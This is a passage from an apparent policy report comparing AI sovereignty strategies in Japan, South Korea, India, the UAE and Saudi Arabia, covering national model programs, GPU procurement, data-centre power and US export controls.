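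Japan took a milder tone with Washington. Four days after the Anthropic order, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said the United States should explain it, according to Swissinfo's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA*. She had already written that access for the Japanese government and some financial institutions was unchanged under an agreement between her ministry and the US Treasury. She may have meant access to an earlier Mythos model, because Anthropic had switched off both new models for everyone.

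On this evidence, Noetra is mainly industrial policy and only secondarily a hedge. A government that mainly feared losing American models would have worked harder to replace what they do best, such as programming and finding security flaws. A model that guides a welding robot would have been little use to a Tokyo bank that lost access to Mythos 5 in June. But Noetra's first model, for reasoning and language, could serve as a modest fallback for ordinary office work.

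### Where Japanese control stops

Japan has stayed close to Washington while building these alternatives. It belongs to Pax Silica, it negotiated its own access to Anthropic's models through the US Treasury, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Tokyo for Noetra's launch. Akazawa presented the partnership with Nvidia as one of the project's strengths.

Nvidia is supplying the 27,500 GPUs, and its design for the site also includes 13,750 of its own central processors, the racks, the networking equipment and the software that makes them work together. Because Nvidia designs these parts as one system, Noetra could not easily replace some of them with Japanese or European products. Companies that use Noetra's models will also be able to get Nvidia's open models and programming tools, which would help them start quickly but tie more of Japanese industry to Nvidia's software and licensing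 terms.

Noetra is as exposed to an American embargo as the European gigafactories are. The risk is greatest before June 2028, while it is waiting for its chips. If they did not arrive, it would have to keep renting from Japanese cloud companies, whose chips are also American.

Under an embargo, Noetra would keep any models it had already trained. NEDO owns them, their parameters would be on computers in Japan, and no foreign company could withdraw them as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. But Japan could not train much better ones, and the field moves so fast that the existing models would lose their value within a year or two.

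## South Korea's national AI program

South Korea is holding a contest to develop its national AI model, whereas Japan picked one company to build its own. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, in which teams led by Korean companies develop general-purpose models and the ministry eliminates the weakest after each round. Two teams should remain in February 2027. The original target was a Korean model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best.

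No team has come close, and in October 2026 the ministry presented plans for a second, much larger program to build a frontier model. South Korea has also been promised up to 260,000 Nvidia chips, but the government has so far confirmed only 10,000 in use.

### How the contest works

Each team is a consortium of a lead developer and partners such as universities and companies that might use the model. SK Telecom's consortium includes Seoul National University, the game company Krafton and the AI chip designer Rebellions.

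The state helps the teams with chips, data and engineering costs. In the second half of 2026 it is providing each remaining team with about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from 768. Renting that many chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, a ministry official says in 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (2026).

Teams can also use their own chips. According to CNAS, SK Telecom trained its first entry, A.X K1, on Nvidia H200s it had bought, starting with 1,024 and ending with 1,536, and the main training took about 73 days. The H200 and H100 have about the same peak speed, so the smallest gigafactory the EU would accept would have roughly 16 times as much computing power as SK Telecom's cluster.

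The ministry scores the models out of 100. Benchmarks, which are standardized tests, count for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. In August 2026, 25 of the benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, and 15 came from a test by a Korean government agency. A panel of 185 members of the public decided 10 of the user evaluation points, but the ministry says their votes did not change the outcome.

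Teams must also design their models in South Korea and train them from scratch. Adapting a foreign open-weight model is not allowed.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, cut the field from five teams to three. NC AI missed the performance standard. Naver Cloud, part of the country's dominant internet company, met it but failed the independence rule. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that the ministry faulted Naver for fine-tuning existing foreign models. Yoo's *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* gives a narrower reason, that Naver had used pretrained image and audio components linked to Chinese organizations. If Yoo is right, borrowed components alone can disqualify a team.

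The ministry then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to bring the field back to four. In August it eliminated Motif, which had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. The table combines the index scores from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) with the ministry's results as reported in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026).

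| Team | Index score, August 2026 | Result of the second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | second, 69.9 points |
| SK Telecom | 35 | first, 70.6 points |
| LG AI Research | 31 | third |

Motif's lead of 16 index points over LG counted for at most 4 points in the ministry's benchmark score. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done worse on usability and practical application, according to *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026). The ministry praised LG for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments, and Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum.

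Motif asked the ministry to publish detailed scores and criteria. Its objection evidently failed, because the same three teams were still competing in October. Based on the published averages, Motif finished less than six points behind SK Telecom, so a different weighting could have kept it in the competition. The choice makes sense if the main aim is a model that Korean companies will use soon, but less sense if the aim is a substitute for American models if access were cut off, when capability would matter most.

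### What the scores show

At the January announcement, Ryu cited Epoch AI's list of "notable" AI models, on which South Korea placed third with 8 models, behind the United States with 43 and China with 30. The count is good evidence that Korean companies can build their own large models, an ability few countries have. But it is a weak measure of quality, because a model far behind the frontier counts as much as the best one.

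The count doesn't measure independence either. It covered all five first-round entries, so it evidently included the Naver model that the ministry had just rejected as too dependent on foreign work. Most of South Korea's eight notable models therefore came from a contest the government had organized.

The index scores are more informative. In August, Motif's score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and was the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. LG has since released a stronger version of its model, K-EXAONE 2.5. In LG's own tests of how well models carry out tasks, it narrowly beat V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on three of four measures and lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of four. 이 points out that V4.1 Flash is a lightweight model and not DeepSeek's best.

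By December the scores looked much worse. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays a Korean report, lists scores of 14 for Upstage's latest model, 9 for SK Telecom's A.X K2 and 8 for LG's K-EXAONE, against 66 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A.X K2 had scored 35 in August, but Artificial Analysis had since replaced its tests, so the lower score does not show that the model got worse. A score of 9 against 66 also does not mean that A.X K2 is a seventh as good as the leader, but it is hard to read these scores as close to 95% of the frontier.

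The gap matters to the public because the government plans to launch a free AI service, called AI for All, on 15 December. Three consortia, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, will run it. At least half of each consortium's usage must go to its own models, designed and trained in South Korea, and at least 30% to models from other Korean companies. The state will not pay for the use of foreign models. The government claims that the service performs 90% as well as paid foreign ones, but an industry source in the Korean report complained that the government had not explained how it measured this.

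According to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), officials justify the free service by comparing basic AI skills to literacy and arithmetic, and they want to prevent a new social divide. The service would also give Korean developers many guaranteed users. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for the service, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 chips and serve 10 million people a day.

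### The frontier program

Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the foundation model project would continue but that South Korea also needed a frontier program. According to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), the government had concluded that AI had advanced too fast for the original target, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared.

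The new program is due to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of government money, which companies must match. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, just over a third as many as Noetra plans to use in Japan. This comes to almost $300,000 per chip, so the chip budget presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs. The remaining 800 billion won is for training data.

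The government will invest the money in exchange for equity in whoever builds the model. In 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진* (2026), Ryu says the contest will not be enough because giving each team a thousand chips spreads resources too thinly to catch up. The companies and experts he consulted agreed that the money should be concentrated. He considers parity with American companies unrealistic and aims for roughly the level of the best Chinese open models.

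Koreans can already download those Chinese models for free. A Korean equivalent would add control, since South Korea could keep improving it if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, and could use it in defense without worrying about what a foreign developer had trained into it. That may be worth $3.5 billion to the government, but a company choosing a model for its call center will probably care more about quality and price.

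Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that South Korea needs both programs. If the frontier program works, companies and public agencies will use its model and ignore the winners of the contest. The ministry has promised to take the two finalists into account when it chooses the frontier developers, but Ryu wants other companies, including start-ups, to have a fair chance. He had not yet decided whether to allow foreign investors.

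The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It gives the science ministry 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). That amount is close to the cost of the frontier program.

### Chips ordered, delivered and running

In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply up to 260,000 chips to South Korea. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government would get 50,000 each, and Naver Cloud would get 60,000. All five plan their own AI computing centers. Most of the chips would belong to private companies, which can use them for their own factories and products.

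The government's share breaks down as follows, according to Soha's *Nvidia giữ cam kết cung cấp 260.000 GPU cho Hàn Quốc* (2026), a Vietnamese report on a ministry statement from November 2026:

- The government is buying about 35,000 chips directly, counted as B200 equivalents. About 21,000 have arrived, and it expects the other 14,000 in early 2027.
- It is arranging another 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center, a planned national facility.

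Some of the chips that have arrived may not be running. Ryu said in November that 10,000 chips bought with a 2025 supplementary budget were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). That is about 4% of the 260,000. It is unclear how many of the other 11,000 are running, or how many chips the four companies have received.

In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known cluster of AI chips operating in South Korea. The ministry's figures could still be right, because some chips probably arrived after June and the government divides the chips among companies, universities and research institutes. Ten thousand chips spread across several sites are useful for research but not for one large training run.

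Electricity may hold South Korea back more than chip deliveries, and chips that arrive before power is available lose value in storage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, amount to more than 200 megawatts of capacity. At that rate, 260,000 chips would need over 500 megawatts. Sites that large usually have to wait for new grid connections, and South Korea often finishes grid upgrades late, which is one reason a large data center there takes an estimated 40 months to open.

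On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The ministry met Nvidia the next day and announced that the supply plan was unchanged. But industry observers warned that some of Nvidia's commitments may have rested on Huang's verbal assurances, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). The chips under contract are probably safe, but the promise of 260,000 chips is less reliable if part of it depended on Huang.

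### Korean processors and Korean memory

South Korea has its own AI chip designers. Rebellions belongs to SK Telecom's team, and FuriosaAI works with Upstage. Their chips are mainly for inference, so they could help run a finished Korean model but would not replace the Nvidia chips needed to train one. Nvidia has agreed to let Korean AI chips connect to its systems through NVLink, its high-speed link between processors. This should make the Korean chips easier to sell, but it makes them depend on Nvidia's cooperation.

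The budget proposal prioritized buying Nvidia chips. It set aside a combined 796 billion won for data center technology, AI for robots and machines, and new semiconductors, about a fifth of the proposed spending on the 10,000 Nvidia chips (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

South Korea is much stronger in memory. Samsung and SK hynix are two of the world's three biggest makers of memory chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Without it, a fast processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia needs Korean memory to make the AI processors that South Korea buys from it.

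None of this would supply South Korea with processors if the United States cut it off, but it would make a cutoff more costly for American companies. Seoul might find this leverage hard to use. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, warns that the country's AI ambitions may conflict with the interests of Samsung and SK hynix shareholders. One likely reason is that both companies profit from selling to the American AI industry.

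### Growth and dependence in official statements

President Lee Jae Myung defended the spending mainly as a way to raise growth. In his budget speech on 2 November, he proposed 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for AI and semiconductors, nearly double the 2026 amount, and said the money would strengthen the economy's growth potential, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). He also called a Korean model "a national strategic asset", and Ryu has described it as a matter of national security. The contest began with the slogan of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

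Yoo writes that the government has also warned repeatedly that giving up on domestic models would leave South Korea strategically dependent on both American and Chinese developers. He wrote this in January 2026, five months before the Anthropic order, so the order cannot have been the original reason for the project.

The order could have influenced the frontier program, which the ministry was considering by August. But when Bae explained the program in October, he talked about cyber threats and problems that AI had not been able to solve before, and did not mention that Koreans had lost access to Anthropic's best models in June. He may have been tactful, because South Korea belongs to Pax Silica and is waiting for tens of thousands of American chips, so its ministers have little to gain from criticizing Washington in public.

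The contest rules are better evidence of hedging than the speeches. A government that cared only about growth would let companies adapt whichever foreign open-weight model worked best, and would not have disqualified Naver for using foreign components. According to Yoo, those components were linked to China, so the rule has so far limited dependence on China more than dependence on the United States.

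## India's subsidized computing

India's national AI program, the IndiaAI Mission, started in March 2024 with a cabinet-approved budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, or about $1.1 billion at 95 rupees to the dollar. That budget has to cover computing power, models, datasets, training courses and investments in start-ups, while South Korea plans to put $3.5 billion into a single frontier model program. With so little money, the Indian government mostly leaves private companies to buy the chips and subsidizes their rental by Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

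India is also courting foreign cloud companies with a tax exemption that lasts until 2047. This second policy has attracted far larger sums, mostly for data centers that will serve customers outside India.

### Cheap hours on private chips

Computing takes the largest share of India's AI budget, 45.6 billion rupees, and models get 19.7 billion, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. "Safe & Trusted AI" gets 0.2 billion, about 0.2% of the total.

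The cabinet originally wanted at least 10,000 GPUs, according to narendramodi.in's *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*. The government counted 38,231 in March 2026 and more than 45,000 in June. Officials call these chips "onboarded", which means a private company has agreed to offer them through a government portal. The state does not own them. The companies include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and several smaller start-ups.

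Companies bid an hourly rate for each type of chip in an auction, and the lowest bid sets the benchmark price. The average bid was 115.85 rupees ($1.22) an hour, against $2.50 to $3 on the world market, according to electronics and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The government then pays up to 40% of the price for approved users. A 40% subsidy brings the average bid to about 70 rupees, close to the 65 rupees ($0.68) that officials usually quote. An Nvidia H100 costs more, since the lowest bid for it was around 140 rupees.

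The 45,000 chips include very different models. H100s made up 12,896 of the first 18,693, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), but the mission also accepts chips from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. An official gave example prices of 168 rupees an hour for AMD's MI300X and 57 for Intel's Gaudi 2. If all 45,000 were H100s, they would have about a fifth of the computing power that the EU requires of its seven gigafactories in their first phase. The chips also belong to 14 or 15 companies, so nobody could use all of them for one training run.

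In February 2026 the government announced 20,000 more chips, which would bring the total to 58,000. The mission's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, said earlier this year that India could reach 100,000 by December. In November C-DAC, a state computing agency, was still choosing companies to supply the next 10,000. It had relaxed the entry rules so that companies with fewer chips could bid, the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reports. The program will therefore almost certainly not reach 100,000 this year.

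### More chips than customers

By the end of July the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), from the news agency ANI. Running nonstop, 45,000 chips would provide that many hours in less than nine days. The approved hours may not include computing time for the companies building large models, which have their own budget line. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and Financial Express cites a report that nearly 80% of the chips sit unused.

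Government bodies are the largest group of users. Of the 190 projects approved by March, they ran 78, start-ups and other small companies ran 46, and academic researchers ran 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

*Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in October 2026, explains why demand is weak. India's big IT companies deploy other people's AI for clients around the world and prefer global clouds. Few Indian start-ups train their own models, and most of the AI products Indians use are foreign and run on foreign clouds. ChatGPT alone has more than 100 million Indian users, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Indian AI start-ups are also short of money. They raised $1.3 billion last year, 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding.

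The government has spent little so far. It spent 0.19 billion rupees in the first fiscal year, cut the second year's budget from 20 billion to 8 billion, and set aside 10 billion for the year that ends in March 2027. If it spends both budgets in full, it will have used about 18% of the mission's money after three of the five years. Spending is low partly because the state pays a subsidy only when someone rents a chip. A 40% subsidy on 9.3 million hours at the average bid would cost about 430 million rupees, less than 1% of the computing budget.

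The government is now changing the terms for the next 10,000 chips. It will buy five years of computing time and hand it out as people apply, much as the EU plans to do with its gigafactories. That moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to taxpayers. The government will also encourage companies to sell spare time "to anyone globally" at commercial rates, as the industry had asked.

Some of those foreign customers may be Chinese. Rhodium Group expects Chinese AI developers, who are short of computing power, to be eager to rent India's spare capacity as long as US export controls leave gaps around remote use. India's subsidy for its own start-ups could then help keep chips running for the developers Washington most wants to hold back.

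### The models so far

Twelve developers won support in the first two rounds, out of more than 500 proposals, according to PIB, the government's press office. They include Sarvam AI, the IT services company Tech Mahindra, and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. By August the number of approved proposals had risen to 20, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February.

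In November the electronics and IT ministry unveiled three more models. Soket AI's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, covers more than 100 human and programming languages, and specializes in mathematics, coding and reasoning. ZenteiQ's Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B are much smaller, and the company trained them from scratch on Google's AI chips. For comparison, SK Telecom's first entry in the Korean contest had 519 billion parameters, according to CNAS. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but models this small are very unlikely to compete with frontier models.

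The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, promotes the new models for machines with no outside connection, such as those in secure government or company networks. A small domestic model is most useful as a hedge there, because no foreign supplier can switch it off or read what users type. Krishnan warned in October that foreign proprietary models can carry Indian data abroad and learn from it, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. He wants a "judicious mix" of measures, including open-weight models, to preserve India's "strategic autonomy".

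India could come to rely on Chinese open-weight models. Rhodium Group writes that Indian attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls" and that Chinese models are an attractive base for sovereign AI. Japanese developers have also built on Chinese models.

### The tax holiday for foreign clouds

India's February 2026 budget exempts eligible foreign cloud companies from tax until 2047 when they use approved Indian data centers to serve customers around the world, according to Mint. State governments also offer cheap land, cheaper electricity and lower duties.

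Estimates of how much companies have pledged to invest in India differ. Rhodium Group counts more than $300 billion in commitments over the past year, while S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026) cites a property consultant's figure of $100 billion since 2019. Reliance's pledge of $110 billion over seven years and Adani's of $100 billion by 2035 make up much of the higher total. Google plans a $15 billion AI site in Visakhapatnam. Construction is a better guide than pledges. India had about 1.8 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in mid-2026, with another 1.3 gigawatts under construction, according to *Renewable energy demand could rise as data centres surge in India* (Usmani, 2026).

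This policy works against independence because it rewards foreign companies for serving foreign customers. Hyperscalers account for roughly 60% of the market, while data centers used only by Indian organizations account for less than 13%, according to the Rhodium figures in Financial Express. American companies will own many of the new chips and decide who gets to use them, so a Google data center in India would not help an Indian ministry that lost access to an American model.

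Hosting does bring some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government can more easily inspect, regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory. India already makes companies keep financial data in the country, and could ask for more. But they also list tax revenue as a main benefit, and India has given up part of it for two decades.

The new data centers may also lose public support. Rhodium Group expects states to come under pressure to revise their incentives once people see that data centers create few jobs. Water is another source of conflict. *The Resource Cost of India's Data Center Expansion* (Ranjan, 2026) points out that most of India's data centers are in its most water-stressed cities, and that no national policy governs how they are built and run.

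### What building a year faster would do

The tax holiday may not be the best way to attract data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries. The United Arab Emirates came first, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. If India could build the data center a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second, ahead of the United States.

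India's low building costs help only modestly, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the investment and cost nearly the same everywhere. Delays matter more. In the model, a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, while losing typical state tax breaks costs it $338 million. A twenty-year tax exemption is more generous than those tax breaks, but the comparison suggests that India could gain at least as much by clearing its queues, at less cost to the treasury.

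Data centers in India can take years to build. Colt, an American company, opened a 100-megawatt data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. A power line between states typically takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. According to Rhodium Group, a data center can need 30 to 40 separate approvals, and India wasted 11% of its solar power in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it.

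The ranking depends on uncertain assumptions. It leaves out the recent war in the Gulf, which could lower the UAE's rank. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also stress that demand affects returns more than any cost they studied. Faster construction would help foreign companies at least as much as Indian ones, so India would gain more computing on its soil but not necessarily more control over it.

### A partner without a treaty

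Unlike Japan, South Korea and most EU members, India has no defense treaty with the United States. It has avoided formal alliances since independence, and its officials want to choose their partners issue by issue. Washington has treated it accordingly. For example, the short-lived 2025 chip rule placed India in the middle tier of countries, whose chip imports were capped.

India still leans toward the West on technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order* describes technology partnerships with Washington, the EU and Japan, and notes that Indian officials seeking a foreign model for digital privacy law consulted Washington and Brussels, not Beijing or Moscow. India joined Pax Silica at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026.

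India is a rival of China, and banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, but its factories need Chinese materials and parts. Rhodium Group writes that Beijing is already obstructing India's attempt to become an alternative manufacturing base and could go further.

Russia has little to offer India in AI, but it matters because India buys Russian oil and weapons, which brings Indian companies into conflict with Western sanctions. In August 2025 the Trump administration added a 25% tariff on Indian goods to penalize India for buying Russian oil.

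India has hosted foreign computing and run foreign models while buying Russian oil, so Rhodium Group goes too far in concluding that a country that does both "cannot be neutral". But neutrality has hurt India, as the tariff showed, and will hurt it more as more of its economy runs on American chips and clouds. India can bargain, because American companies need places to build and engineers to install their products. Rhodium expects it to ask for reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a role in allied manufacturing.

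### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian company that runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat and is 49% owned by the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A few days later, because of the EU's decision rather than an American one, Microsoft suspended Nayara's Outlook email and Teams accounts.

Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from services it had paid for. Microsoft restored the accounts by the end of the month, before the court had ruled. Microsoft, an American company, probably enforced European sanctions in India because it has large operations in Europe and has to obey EU law there.

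Europeans worry that Washington could order American companies to cut them off, and some want European suppliers instead. A European supplier would have been no safer for Nayara, because EU sanctions bind European companies directly. An Indian supplier would have been safer, and Nayara reportedly turned to the Indian email provider Rediff while its accounts were down. Cheap GPU hours would not have helped, because the company had lost ordinary office software.

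## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan to build much more computing power than the European Union's public program would. The UAE's largest site, near Abu Dhabi, is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, over five times the combined minimum for all seven European gigafactories at full size. American companies supply the chips for both countries, help build the sites and plan to use much of the capacity.

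Europe, Japan, South Korea and India want at least some computing or models that Washington cannot withdraw. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are trying to secure their supply by becoming valuable to Washington and American companies. "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging," its ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026).

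### The Abu Dhabi campus

People often confuse the UAE-US AI Campus with Stargate UAE, which is its first gigawatt. The full campus is planned to cover about 26 square kilometers and hold up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. The Emirati AI company G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 is responsible for construction, and OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the finished cluster. The other 4 gigawatts are still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

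Reports of the cost show the same confusion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January that the 5-gigawatt campus would cost more than $30 billion. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The Reuters figure is more plausible, since the 9-gigawatt machine that researchers projected for 2030 would cost $200 billion, or about $22 billion per gigawatt.

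The partners expect the first 200 megawatts to start running by the end of 2026. Khazna, the Emirati company constructing the buildings, said in August that it had enclosed two 100-megawatt data centers within about a year of the project's announcement and would hand them over on time (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026)). In June, officials said the first phase would be 500 megawatts (Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026)), but Khazna and Reuters both give 200. In late October, The National reported that it was still unclear how far the work had progressed.

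The US government has licensed chips for the site in stages. On 19 November 2025 it let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Al Otaiba said in May that the first batch had arrived. That many chips would need a little over 70 megawatts, based on the power per chip that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's site in Texas. The first two buildings could hold almost three times as many, so the rest would have to come from later approvals or from the American partners' own imports.

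Electricity is the UAE's main attraction for these partners. In the United States, projects totaling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection, while in the UAE state-backed companies plan the power plants, the lines and much of the demand together. They still have a lot to build. The National calculates that Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do now, and the full campus would use a quarter as much as the whole country does. A solar plant with enough batteries to deliver a steady gigawatt is due in 2027, and state companies are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers.

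### Humain

Saudi Arabia launched its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owned all of it until 1 November 2026, when the state oil company Aramco took 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034.

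TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that by September Humain had opened a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which government bodies and companies were using. A cluster of AMD chips, connected with Cisco equipment, was also in service. The number of chips in each is unclear. In October Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips, most of them still subject to final agreements (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The table lists Humain's larger projects. The Amazon and xAI plans in it come from Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, an Arabic report from around the end of 2025.

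| Project | Planned size | User or operator | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 14 megawatts, about 6,000 chips | Humain's cloud customers | from late 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | 70 megawatts, about 21,000 chips | an unnamed American customer (50 megawatts) and Humain's cloud | from mid-2027 |
| Campus at Neom, on the Red Sea | 100 megawatts under construction, 360 in the first phase | DataVolt owns and runs it; Nebius would rent up to 50 megawatts | from late 2027 |
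| AMD and Cisco | up to 1 gigawatt | Humain's customers | by 2030, first part running |
| Amazon zone in Riyadh | up to 150,000 Nvidia chips | Amazon runs it | none given |
| xAI data centers | main site over 500 megawatts | Elon Musk's xAI | none given |

Humain also says it will have 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The projects in the table dated 2027 or earlier total less than 200 megawatts. Amazon and xAI could add a lot, but Humain will almost certainly miss the target if the target refers to chips in operation. The figure makes more sense if it includes buildings and power connections that don't have chips yet. In November Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to finance grid equipment for up to 1 gigawatt of computing, but only 25 megawatts of chips.

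Humain's first international anchor customer is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, but their agreement is only preliminary. According to EnterpriseAM, Humain needs paying tenants to justify its spending and wants to sign them before it builds, so that it can use their contracts to raise money from outside investors. The EU's gigafactories have the same problem, but Humain can offer cheap electricity and has two rich state owners.

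AMD, Cisco and Humain all describe their cluster as strengthening Saudi Arabia's "AI sovereignty" (The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026)). They mean that customers get more control over where their data is and how they adapt and govern their models. A Saudi ministry that would otherwise rent servers abroad does gain this control. But Humain's suppliers, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco, are all American, so buying from several of them protects it against one company's delays or prices but not against a decision by the US government.

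### What Washington asked for in return

The November 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain. The Commerce Department made it conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list them. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* raised the idea of publishing them. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

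In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms. A new rule, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups import advanced AI chips without a license:

- agencies of the UAE government, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

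Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, although the department promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. No other Middle Eastern country, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Humain still needs export approval for its chips.

The eight American companies' permission has no end date, but G42 and Core42's expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or the Commerce Department renews it. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a client note from the law firm Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives the date as 10 April. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that American export control experts had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Registering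 the company in an American state might be enough, or the department might want Americans to own most of it.

G42 has taken the condition seriously enough to discuss selling a majority stake to American companies, Bloomberg reported in September. Microsoft already holds a $1.5 billion stake and a board seat. No deal was final, and in November G42 said only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with the rules. A sale would give the UAE a steadier supply of chips, but the country would lose control of the company it built to become a leader in AI, and European governments would not consider that sovereignty.

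The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran as a main reason for the new rule, along with its trade and investments in the United States. Emirati forces carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Ten days before the rule took effect, the department lifted its order against Anthropic, an order that had shut out citizens of every ally. Allies could reasonably conclude that Washington treats access to AI as a reward and that they might have to keep earning it.

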